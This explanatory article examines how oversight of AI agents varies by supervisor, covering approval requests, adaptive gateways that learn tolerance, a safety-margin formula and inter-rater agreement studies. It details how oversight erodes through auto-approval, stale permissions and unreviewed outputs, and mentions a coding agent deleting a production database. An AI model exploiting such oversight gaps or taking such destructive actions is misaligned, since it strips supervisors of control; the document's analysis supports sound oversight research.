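# AI oversight standards that depend on which human supervises

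## What it means for oversight to depend on the supervisor

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to act on a person's behalf, for example by editing files, running commands, sending messages or buying things. Because some of these actions can do damage, the makers of agents usually let a person, called the supervisor, approve, refuse or interrupt them. Oversight depends on the supervisor when one supervisor would stop an action that the same agent, on the same task, could carry out under another.

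To some extent this is true of any work that people supervise. But some newer software widens the gap by itself, because it learns from each supervisor's past answers when to ask and when to go ahead.

### Approval requests and levels of autonomy

In an approval request, the agent pauses and asks the supervisor for consent before it acts. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for personal agents that halts the agent when it tries to use a tool (the software through which it acts, such as a command line) that requires consent. The system sends the person the tool's name, the proposed inputs and the reason for the action, then waits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval of this kind in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source systems they examined.

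An auto-approval occurs when a proposed action runs without such a pause. Auto-approvals are now normal in at least one widely used product, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent by default no longer asks about each action on most plans. An automated check allows or blocks actions, and the agent goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

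People set how much an agent does unasked. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and separates this from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult someone before every step, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and illustrates each with the same agent and the same request for a research report on generative AI in the United States.

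| Role of the user | Division of work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | The user looks for sources; the agent suggests search queries and completes code |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | The agent reads and summarises; the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts; the user gives direction | The user wants no data analysis until the research questions are ready, and the agent redoes its plan |
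| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | The user supplies a login and confirms the format of the report |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log or switch it off | The user receives a finished report |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scheme's five levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones. Most of what follows concerns the approver. Feng and colleagues list "customizable conditions for seeking approval" among an approver's controls, and two supervisors could easily choose different conditions.

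A person rarely holds one role for a whole session, because an agent's autonomy can vary from action to action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes autonomy as a parameter that an operator can adjust per task, per tool and per organisational policy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) gives a deployed example from scientific computing. In its default mode, the agent edits files in the user's project and data folders without asking, so the user is close to an observer for those edits. It always asks before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, since an edit there could change the agent's own permissions. It also asks before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands, which makes the same user an approver for jobs.

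There can also be more than two outcomes. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that checks each proposed action against fixed prohibitions and then scores it. Depending on the score, the action runs silently, runs with a line in the summary for later inspection, or waits for the developer. Permissions also depend on one another. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) points out that an agent allowed to place an order must also be allowed to fill the cart and read the card details, so a user who approves the order also approves those steps.

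### Where the differences come from

Two supervisors of the same agent can get different protection because they judge differently, because they choose different settings, or because the system has adapted to each of them. These causes may look identical in a log, but they require very different remedies.

Differences in judgement are clearest when supervisors answer the same questions and can't change the settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty-four of these people had to decide on every action. Of the 34, 12 let the agent read private messages, 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling, and 30 let it phone the airport, though all three actions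 were equally outside the task. All 34 saw the same wording on the screen, so the differences came from the people. The exact proportions may not carry over to an office, because the day was a short simulation with nothing real at stake.

A refusal isn't automatically the right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play several kinds of reviewer and label 125 actions of a coding agent. The "cautious" reviewer marked 45 as safe, and the "pragmatic" one marked 87. These reviewers were simulated and built to disagree, but sensible engineers might well disagree too about many of the actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server.

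Settings are the decisions a supervisor makes in advance. Another 35 of Yan's participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For access to private information, 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". Settings seem to vary more among working developers. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking them. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow any Python or Node program, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

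Loose settings can lead to damage. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that gave the agent write access it didn't need. But a supervisor who uses loose settings isn't necessarily inattentive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users auto-approve more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Presumably, some of them have switched from reviewing actions in advance to watching the agent as it works.

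Adaptation, by contrast, can happen without anyone deciding on it. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) has the system estimate a supervisor's tolerance, meaning how risky an action that person will approve, from their approvals and denials. Hedwig does something similar with a small statistical model that it updates after every decision. Five approvals of edits to one file make the agent less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, and three denials make it more likely to ask. The stored estimates and settings form a supervisor profile, which the system then uses to make some of the decisions the supervisor would otherwise make.

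Oversight that depends on the supervisor is attractive because people differ in what they want to delegate. One user is happy for an agent to buy things within a budget, as Cui and colleagues note, while another wants to see every transaction. A system that learns this spares both of them trouble. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) found in *Preference Is Not Permission* that a few dozen answers from one person were often enough to predict fairly well where that person would let a shopping agent buy without asking.

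Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval of permission requests may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, and that a system shouldn't treat it alone as a wish to have the same decision made automatically in future. They interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115. A third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kind of request again and again. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a rush to deliver.

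Suppose a developer with a Friday deadline approves five edits to a file without reading them, and an adaptive agent records five approvals. By Monday the developer is reading carefully again, but the agent no longer asks about that file because it has treated a temporary habit as a lasting preference. This is hard to correct, because the developer would have to refuse an edit to change the agent's estimate of what needs approval, and the agent has stopped asking. Wang and colleagues make a related complaint about "always allow" buttons, which widen an agent's boundaries with each click and offer no principled way to narrow them again. Hedwig does let developers inspect the learned preferences and revoke them one at a time, but this only helps those who think to check.

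### The safety margin

To compare supervisors it helps to have one number for the protection that each arrangement provides. Let *a* be the share of harmful actions that the system auto-approves, and let *d* be the supervisor's catch rate: the share of harmful actions put before the supervisor that the supervisor refuses. A harmful action is stopped only if the system asks about it and the person then says no. The safety margin, the share of harmful proposed actions stopped before they take effect, is therefore

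m = (1 − a) × d

Consider an invented agent that proposes 1,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful, and three supervisors who might be in charge of it.

| Supervisor | a | d | Harmful actions auto-approved | Harmful actions put to the supervisor | Refused | Get through | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
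| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 0.04 |

A and B catch the same share of what they see, but B gives the agent more latitude, so it asks B about far fewer actions. C differs from B in skill, or at least in attention. The agent asks both about the same four actions, and C approves nearly all of them.

Tightening B's settings to match A's would stop three more harmful actions a week. The same change for C would stop one every two weeks, because C would refuse only one in ten of the extra harmful requests. Auditors who count only the harmful actions each supervisor approves by hand will rate A and C as equals, because each approves 3.6 a week (A misses 40% of nine, and C misses 90% of four).

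Both values of *d* are plausible. Yan's participants who decided on every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the task. Refusals were much rarer in a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. That figure may be low for people with something to lose, because the testers weren't working on their own code and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with its own automated check. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this average also can't separate the careful testers from the careless ones.

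The formula counts every harmful action as equally bad, and it has no term for actions that a rule blocks outright or for a supervisor who interrupts an agent before the damage is complete. More seriously, it treats *a* and *d* as independent. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer tires as requests accumulate, so asking about everything lets more harmful actions through than asking about roughly two thirds of actions. That result follows from the assumed fatigue. Yan's data suggest the opposite: participants with standing rules faced fewer requests, yet approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, against 40% among those who were asked about everything. Part of that gap may be selection, since people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. It is safest to measure *d* again after changing *a*.

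An adaptive system links the two even more closely, because a supervisor who refuses almost nothing teaches the agent to ask less. A low *d* therefore tends to lead to a high *a*. One would expect an inattentive supervisor to end up with C's numbers in such a system, even without ever opening the settings.

Anyone responsible for such an agent has to understand how it learns a supervisor's tolerance, measure how much the supervisors differ, and decide which of those differences may change what the agent does on its own. They then need to set an institutional floor (a minimum that no supervisor profile can lower) and rules for who receives which approval request and for handing a running agent from one person to the next. After that, someone has to keep monitoring the level of scrutiny, which can fall without anyone noticing, and auditing what the system has learned.

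## How a system learns one supervisor's tolerance

The method with the most complete mathematics is Ou's proposed "policy gateway", a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides whether each proposed action runs, stops or goes to the supervisor. Ou has tried it only in simulation, but simpler versions are already on the market. Ou notes in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (2026) that an approval service called HumanLayer uses past approvals to auto-approve similar requests.

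### From answers to a probability of approval

When the agent proposes an action, the gateway records the tool, the inputs and the file or other resource the action would affect. It also records the state of the code, the task and the session history as context. Together, these form the description *x*. The supervisor then approves or denies the action.

Ou assumes that each supervisor has a hidden score *f*(*x*) for every action in every context, and that this score fixes the chance of approval:

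P(approve) = Φ(*f*(*x*))

Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve), converts any score into a probability of approval. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 84%, 2 means 98% and −1 means 16%. The model allows for some inconsistency, since a supervisor whose score for an action is 1 will still refuse it about one time in six.

Nobody can observe *f* directly, so the gateway estimates it from the answers with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered observations. Every action starts with the same rough estimate and high uncertainty. Each answer changes the estimate for the action it concerns, changes the estimates for similar actions less, and reduces the uncertainty for all of them. For any new action, the method gives a mean μ (the best estimate of the score) and a variance σ² (how uncertain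 that estimate is).

Similarity is the product of three factors: how alike the tools and their inputs are, how alike the contexts are, and how close together in time the two decisions fall. Because the factors multiply, a past answer counts for little if any one of them is low. If a supervisor approved writing a file to the source folder, that is good evidence that they would approve writing one to the test folder. If they refused a command that deletes a database table, the gateway becomes more likely to request approval for a different command that empties the table. A tool that resembles nothing in the history keeps its starting estimate, which Ou sets so that the gateway requests approval.

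The time factor makes old answers fade. For decisions number *t* and *t*′ it is

exp(−|*t* − *t*′| / λ)

where λ controls how fast the gateway forgets. Ou includes this because tolerance drifts: supervisors tend to be cautious early in a project and become more permissive as familiar actions go well.

Yes-or-no answers make the exact calculation intractable, so Ou uses a standard shortcut called the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable scores and fits a bell curve around them. The predicted probability that the supervisor would approve a new action is then

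*p* ≈ Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

The square root pulls uncertain predictions towards 50%. The gateway allows the action if *p* is above an upper threshold, blocks it if *p* is below a lower one, and asks the supervisor if *p* is in between.

### Scoring a new action

Suppose, using invented figures, that a supervisor has just approved ten writes to a project's source folder. Every action starts with an estimate of mean 0 and variance 4, and the gateway allows actions above 0.85 and blocks those below 0.15.

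The most probable score for the source-folder writes is the value of *f* that maximises 10 log Φ(*f*) − *f*²/8. The first term increases as *f* fits the ten approvals better, and the second lowers the total as *f* moves away from the starting estimate. The maximum is at about 2.04, and the approximation gives a variance of about 0.76.

Now the agent proposes a write to the test folder, which the supervisor has never answered a question about. If its similarity to the earlier writes is 0.9, then

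μ = 0.9 × 2.04 = 1.84

σ² = 4 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.9² × 0.76 = 1.38

*p* ≈ Φ(1.84 / √2.38) = Φ(1.19) = 0.88

This is above 0.85, so the write goes ahead without a question. The table compares it with three other proposals.

| Proposed action | Similarity to the ten approvals | μ | σ² | *p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the source folder | 1 | 2.04 | 0.76 | 0.94 | Allow |
| Write to the test folder | 0.9 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 0.88 | Allow |
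| Write to the test folder 200 decisions later, with λ = 400 and no new answers | 0.55 | 1.11 | 3.03 | 0.71 | Ask |
| Delete a database table | 0.1 | 0.20 | 3.97 | 0.54 | Ask |

If the supervisor had denied all ten writes, the test-folder write would have scored 0.12 and the gateway would have blocked it.

This calculation doesn't measure how much damage an action could do. It uses reversibility only as one factor in how similar two actions are. The gateway would apply the same threshold of 0.85 to a test file and a production database if it had enough approvals for both.

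### Results in simulation

According to Ou, no public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions as that person's tolerance changes over a project. Ou therefore wrote a simulated supervisor whose tolerance was known, so that the gateway's estimates could be checked against it. The agent had 18 tools, which it could use on resources at eight levels of sensitivity in seven kinds of task. The simulated supervisor's trust grew over time and then dropped abruptly at decision 750. While trust was low, the supervisor also vetoed irreversible actions on sensitive resources. The gateway received the risk attributes of each action but had to infer the trust level and the veto from the supervisor's answers.

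Ou ran this six times, with 1,500 decisions in each run. The gateway spent the first 560 decisions learning. Ou used the next 490 to set the two thresholds, then kept them fixed for the last 450 while the gateway kept learning. For comparison, Ou ran a simpler learner that treated every tool separately and so couldn't apply evidence from one tool to another.

| | Gateway, threshold-setting phase | Gateway, final phase | Separate tools, threshold-setting phase | Separate tools, final phase |
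|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions decided automatically | 68% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 99.7% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the simulated supervisor, and a false allow is an action the gateway let through that the supervisor would have refused.

The main figures of 68%, 97.3% and 2.4% look slightly better than they should because they come from the phase on which Ou tuned the thresholds. The final phase is a fairer test in that respect, but it contains no sudden change in tolerance. So neither phase shows how well thresholds chosen in advance work when a supervisor abruptly becomes stricter.

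In this simulation, sharing evidence between similar actions clearly helped, mostly by preventing needless refusals. The gateway had never asked about writing to a test folder, yet it made the right decision about that action 98.7% of the time, against 66.7% for the simpler learner. The two learners had nearly the same false-allow rate in the threshold-setting phase, so almost all of the simpler learner's extra errors must have been refusals of actions that the supervisor would have approved.

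A system that always asks would need 940 questions for the last 940 decisions. Ou counts 508, which is a worthwhile reduction. But the gateway sent 32% of actions to the supervisor in one phase and 36% in the other, which implies only about 315 questions, and Ou doesn't explain the difference. Both counts are well above the 10–15% of actions that Ou expects a trained gateway to send to a person. In an essay, Ou traces this target to a framework from the company Galileo.

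### Permissions that nobody rechecks

Ou found no advantage in the gateway's method of asking only about uncertain actions, where the answer is hardest to predict, over asking the same number of questions at random. Accuracy near the boundary between approval and refusal was 76.5% for the gateway's method and 78.4% for random questions, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. Random questions also did slightly better when Ou removed the sudden change in trust (83.9% against 80.6%), so that change does not explain the result.

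Ou's explanation is the same problem that the developer with the Friday deadline ran into. Once the gateway has a confident estimate for an action, it stops referring it to the supervisor, so the estimate stays wrong if the supervisor becomes stricter. The gateway also keeps blocking actions after a supervisor becomes more permissive, because the supervisor never gets the chance to approve them.

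Fading old answers should help. In the worked example, after 200 decisions the system would again ask before writing to the test folder. But Ou points out that fading only reduces the weight of old evidence and doesn't by itself generate new questions. A large λ or a steady supply of approvals for similar actions can keep a stale permission in force for a long time.

An obvious fix is for the gateway to ask occasionally about actions it would otherwise allow. If it asked about a random 2% of them, the supervisor of an agent with 500 auto-approvals a week would get only ten extra questions a week. But if the supervisor has changed their mind about the kind of action that makes up just 20 of those 500, a relevant question would come up only about once every two and a half weeks. Ou suggests a rule that chooses questions by how much the gateway would learn from the answer and accounts for the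 age of the evidence, but leaves it to future work.

### A simpler learner in a working agent

Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, estimates tolerance with logistic regression. This method gives each feature of an action a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. The 13 features include the size of the edit, how much of the code it affects, earlier approvals and denials, and the agent's stated confidence.

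The thresholds matter as much as the learning. In one demonstration, Hedwig ran actions silently above a score of 0.90 and asked for approval only below 0.20. If the score estimates the probability of approval, Hedwig would go ahead with an action that the developer had only a 25% chance of approving. Ou's gateway would ask about that action under any sensible setting.

Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig 20 invented decisions from a cautious developer, or 20 from a permissive one, repeated three times. Hedwig then carried out the same 11 write operations for each developer, asking the cautious one about six and the permissive one about four. This is direct evidence that learning alone can change which actions reach a supervisor, though it comes from a single run with invented histories.

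It's unclear how much of the difference came from the learned weights, because Hedwig also has a blunt rule that relaxes some checks for anyone who approves at least 90% of requests, and the permissive developer had approved 95%. Under the sign convention Shukla and colleagues give, the weight on risky kinds of change moved towards approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one, which is the opposite of what one would expect. This may only be a slip in describing the convention, but someone inspecting a stored profile would need to be able to tell.

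### Other people's answers

Ou and Shukla and colleagues use one supervisor's answers. When that supervisor has given few answers, a system can also draw on other people's. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* for the narrower decision of whether an agent may use a piece of personal data, such as an address or a passport number.

In an online study, 205 people in the United States each trained an imaginary assistant. For every request, they could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. A quarter of the permission questions included requests for data that the task didn't need.

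Wu and colleagues then predicted these answers in two ways. They gave a language model each person's earlier answers, age range, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. They also used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many product recommendations, which finds people with similar records and predicts that they will keep answering alike. The two methods combined matched the participants' answers 85.1% of the time.

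With no past answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%. Always predicting permission would have been slightly more accurate, because 69.3% of the answers in the test were permissions. Including the person's answers from one to four past queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7%, so even a small amount of personal history improved predictions. Each query could involve several pieces of data, so the system often had more than four answers to use.

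However, the test left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, but when the task needed the data, participants gave one of those answers less than half the time. Otherwise, they wanted the assistant to ask again. A deployed system would also have to recognise those cases, and the 85.1% figure does not measure how well it would do so.

The errors that matter most for oversight are those where the model wrongly predicts permission. It predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests that participants wanted to always refuse. Restricting it to confident predictions raised overall accuracy to 94.4% but covered only about a quarter of requests. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. One participant shared data freely for travel and health but refused for finance and shopping, and the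 model was right about that person only 49% of the time.

Collaborative filtering alone reached 83.3%, and the language model working from the person's own answers reached 84.4%. The system therefore did about equally well whether it examined someone's own record in detail or used it only to find similar people. Most participants agreed with one another about most data, so relying on similar people's answers works well on average.

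Collaborative filtering can fail a supervisor who disagrees with otherwise similar supervisors. For example, ten supervisors might give similar answers about most things, and nine of them might also approve changes to a shared configuration file. The tenth would refuse but hasn't yet been asked. Collaborative filtering would predict approval, so the strictest supervisor would get only the protection that the other nine chose. If those nine became careless, it would also loosen the tenth's profile. The model that Wu and colleagues built usually followed the recommendations from collaborative filtering even when they were wrong. Those recommendations were correct 89.5% of the time for the participants the model predicted worst, compared with 99.5% for the group it predicted best.

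Borrowing could also protect people, since a system supervised by a careless newcomer to a careful team would keep some of the team's caution. But an organisation should know whether borrowing is making its system more cautious or less. It should probably also leave out demographic data. Older participants were less willing to grant permanent permission, so a model that knows a new supervisor's age may ask a 55-year-old about the same action more often than a 25-year-old, which an employer would struggle to defend.

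### Promotion that requires a signature

With the methods described so far, an agent's autonomy can grow without anyone deciding that it should. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a framework that requires a person to approve each increase. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It first observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then prepares outputs that a person must approve before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

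The evidence for promotion is the correction rate. For a window *W* of consecutive outputs, this is

ρ(*W*) = (outputs in *W* that needed a human correction) / (all outputs in *W*)

After an initial observation period, for which a person's authorisation is enough, promotion from one level to the next has these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃).
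- The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit: ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ_corr.
- If there is a validated automatic measure of quality, at least a proportion *p* of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable score on it.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has a record of this.

Demotion happens automatically, without authorisation, when ρ(*W*) rises above another limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. To be promoted again, the skill has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation. This asymmetry makes sense because an unnecessary promotion may let harmful work through, which is worse than the extra reviewing time an unnecessary demotion takes.

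The first condition oddly excludes agents that perform well from the start. With windows of 50 outputs and a limit of 10%, an agent that needs 15, 11, 7 and then 4 corrections goes from 30% to 8% and qualifies. An agent that needs 2 corrections in every window has a lower rate throughout, 4%, but never qualifies because it never improves. An agent that makes no mistakes can't qualify either. Anyone adopting the rule would want an exception for skills that start out good.

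A more serious problem arises at the top level, where the person intervenes only in exceptional cases and many outputs get no review. The person can't correct outputs they don't review, so the correction rate will tend to fall whether or not the work is good. Promotion thus removes much of the evidence that would trigger demotion, just as a confident estimate in Ou's gateway stops the flow of answers that could change it. The remaining safeguards are the check for unfamiliar inputs and any automatic measure of quality.

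Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and planting occasional test items, but the promotion formula includes neither. The reviewer whose corrections count as evidence may also authorise the promotion. In their small pilot, a language model graded the quality of written answers to 40–60 prompts per condition, and no skill was promoted or demoted, so the results don't help settle these questions.

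### Predicted approval and safety

All of these systems treat the supervisor's behaviour as the standard of correctness. Ou measures agreement with a simulated supervisor, and Wu and colleagues measure agreement with people's answers. Shukla and colleagues used a separate language model to judge which actions Hedwig should have asked about, but it based its ratings on each developer's stated preferences. It rated four of the 11 operations as needing the cautious developer's review and none as needing the permissive developer's. Weber and Taneja treat a low number of corrections by the supervisor as the main evidence of competence.

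People approve many actions they shouldn't. Among the 34 of Yan's participants who decided on every action, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, 12 let it read recent bank transactions, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass, though nobody had asked for any of these actions. A profile that predicted each of these 34 people's decisions with 100% accuracy would let through the same 40% of out-of-task actions that they approved.

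High accuracy can be a bad sign. If a supervisor approves 95 of every 100 requests without reading them, a program that approves everything will match the supervisor's decisions 95% of the time. A supervisor who reads each request and refuses some for subtle reasons is harder to predict. Wu and colleagues found that their model did best on the tools for which participants tended to grant more permissions. Anyone comparing two profiles by accuracy alone could easily prefer the worse supervisor's profile.

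Careless approvals can do more harm when the system generalises from them. In the worked example, the ten approvals would have opened up the test folder whether or not the supervisor had read the requests. If one of the source-folder writes was harmful, approving it by hand allowed only that write. Once the gateway learns from the approval, it may allow similar harmful writes in other folders without showing them to the supervisor.

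Supervisors can't be expected to notice this themselves. Participants in Yan's study reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems, including the one under which they stopped the fewest out-of-task actions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants shared data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary.

A system could learn about safety as well as approval if, as Ou suggests, its starting estimates came from R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. These labels would add some outside judgement at first, but the supervisor's own answers would gradually outweigh them. The quality of the history also matters. When Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, gave the predictor from Wu and colleagues a history of correct answers, it let through far fewer unneeded actions, though also somewhat fewer needed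 ones. A real supervisor's history will include mistakes, and a system that learns only from approvals can't tell which approvals were mistaken.

How much a supervisor's approval counts depends on who bears the consequences. If an agent uses someone's own music history or spends their own $25, that person's approval is almost enough to make the action acceptable, and predicting it well is a reasonable goal. Approval counts for much less when a single engineer supervises an agent that can change a database thousands of customers depend on. The engineer's tolerance for risk is only one of several considerations, and the customers had no chance to say how much risk they would accept.

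## Measuring how far supervisors differ

An agent's log is a poor guide to which of two supervisors is stricter, because they are asked to approve different actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are routine and 100 are doubtful. Two engineers, Ana and Ben, would approve all the routine ones and the same 70 doubtful ones. Ana is asked about every action and approves 97%. Ben has written rules that let routine actions run without approval, so he is asked only about the doubtful ones and approves 70%. Ben looks far stricter in the log, although he and Ana have the same standards.

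### The same actions for every supervisor

To compare Ana and Ben fairly, someone has to ask them both about the same actions. Psychologists who study unwanted variation in judgement call this a noise audit. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* describes a version taken from the book *Noise*, which starts with a project team that includes experts in the subject. For an AI agent, the team could proceed like this:

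1. Take 100 to 150 proposed actions from the agent's logs, with the context a supervisor would have seen. Include routine actions, doubtful ones and some that are clearly harmful.
2. Write down what each possible answer means, and try the instructions on a few people first.
3. Have each supervisor answer alone, in a different random order.
4. A few weeks later, ask the same people about some of the same actions again, mixed with new ones so that the old ones are harder to recognise.
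5. Compare each person's earlier and later answers, then compare the answers of different people.

The trial run in step 2 is worthwhile because it can reveal misunderstood instructions. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three people mark where someone should have interrupted a coding agent. One of them initially marked 53 of 56 actions, apparently because they thought the task was to describe each step. Modgil had to clarify the instructions and ask for new answers.

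The repeats in step 4 show how much of the variation comes from individuals' own inconsistency. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy at different times had a correlation of only 0.61. Differences between people can be much larger. According to the economics website Econlib, William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges the same cases in 1977, and the judges' recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days with a $100 fine to five years in prison.

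*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) came close to this procedure for AI agents. Three computer-science students each judged 156 short scenarios in which an agent was about to do something, such as delete a file or move a meeting. They chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Any two students chose the same response for 63–69% of the scenarios. Students gave the same response to a reworded version of an earlier scenario 83% of the time. They therefore agreed with themselves more than with each other, though there were only 16 reworded scenarios and no planned gap of several weeks.

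### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who answer at random will still agree on many actions, so the raw percentage of agreement is hard to interpret. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The table shows how two of Pochampally's students, A and C, answered the simpler question of whether the agent should act. Pochampally gives the totals and the rate of agreement, and the other numbers follow from them.

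| | C: act | C: don't act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: act | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| A: don't act | 17 | 66 | 83 |
| Total | 76 | 80 | 156 |

The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of scenarios on which the two agreed. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, if each had said "act" at their own actual rate but without looking at the scenarios.

*p*ₒ = (59 + 66) / 156 = 0.801

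*p*ₑ = (73/156 × 76/156) + (83/156 × 80/156) = 0.501

κ = (0.801 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Agreement between A and C was 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more people. It uses the same formula, but *p*ₒ is the average share of pairs who agree, and *p*ₑ comes from everyone's answers pooled. All three students agreed on whether the agent should act in 103 scenarios and split two to one in the other 53. In a split, only one of the three pairs agrees, so *p*ₒ = (103 + 53/3) / 156 = 0.77. The students said "act" in 45% of their answers, which makes *p*ₑ 0.51 and Fleiss' kappa 0.54.

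On a common scale, this counts as "moderate" agreement. An organisation may find it more useful to know that in 53 of 156 scenarios, about a third, whether the agent went ahead would have depended on which student was in charge. Confidence did not predict these disagreements. Student C gave the maximum confidence rating to 155 of the 156 answers, yet disagreed with A on 31 scenarios and with B on 41.

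Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two supervisors each refuse 30 of 1,000 actions but have only 10 refusals in common. They agree on 96% of the actions, but they would agree on 94% by chance, so kappa is only 0.31. Here the low kappa reflects a real difference, because each supervisor approved two thirds of the actions the other refused. But with so few refusals, changing a handful of answers would change kappa a lot, which is a good reason to include more doubtful and harmful actions in the test than the agent would normally propose.

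Agreement also depends on how precisely the question is worded. *DelegationBench* asked whether an agent had enough permission and information to act, which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts with detailed guidelines marked which steps of an agent's work were harmful, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.82. The two studies used different material, so the high agreement can't be attributed to the guidelines alone. Still, an organisation that finds low agreement should check whether its supervisors understood the question the same way before it concludes that they have different standards.

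### General leniency and disagreement about particular cases

A and C were almost equally lenient. A would have let the agent act 73 times and C 76 times, but they gave different answers to 31 scenarios. In 14 of them only A would have let the agent act, and in 17 only C would have. These disagreements nearly cancelled out in the totals, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would think A and C were interchangeable.

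This suggests a way to separate the two kinds of difference. The gap between two people's totals is the smallest number of disagreements that their difference in general leniency could produce. Any further disagreements must come from different views of particular cases, or from inconsistency.

| Pair | Only the first-named would act | Only the second-named would act | Disagreements | Due to leniency | Remainder | κ |
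|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 14 | 17 | 31 | 3 | 28 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 23 | 11 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 0.56 |
| B and C | 13 | 28 | 41 | 15 | 26 | 0.47 |

For every pair, most of the disagreement was about particular cases. These figures can't show how much of the rest reflects settled views and how much reflects carelessness or mood. The students would have to answer the same questions again to separate the two.

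Turan's simulated reviewers show the opposite pattern. Their Fleiss' kappa across three labels (safe, needing approval or blocked) was 0.52. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one labelled 45, so they disagreed on at least 42. Even if they had ranked all the actions in the same order of risk, those totals would have limited their kappa on whether an action was safe to 0.39. Their kappa across all three labels was 0.42. The cautious reviewer agreed much more with a third reviewer, who was strict about compliance (0.71).

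A change in attitude to risk was enough to change the label on at least a third of the actions, even though the same information was available each time. The result can't show how much real engineers differ, because these reviewers were built to disagree. Simulated reviewers are still an easy way to find contestable actions for a later test with people.

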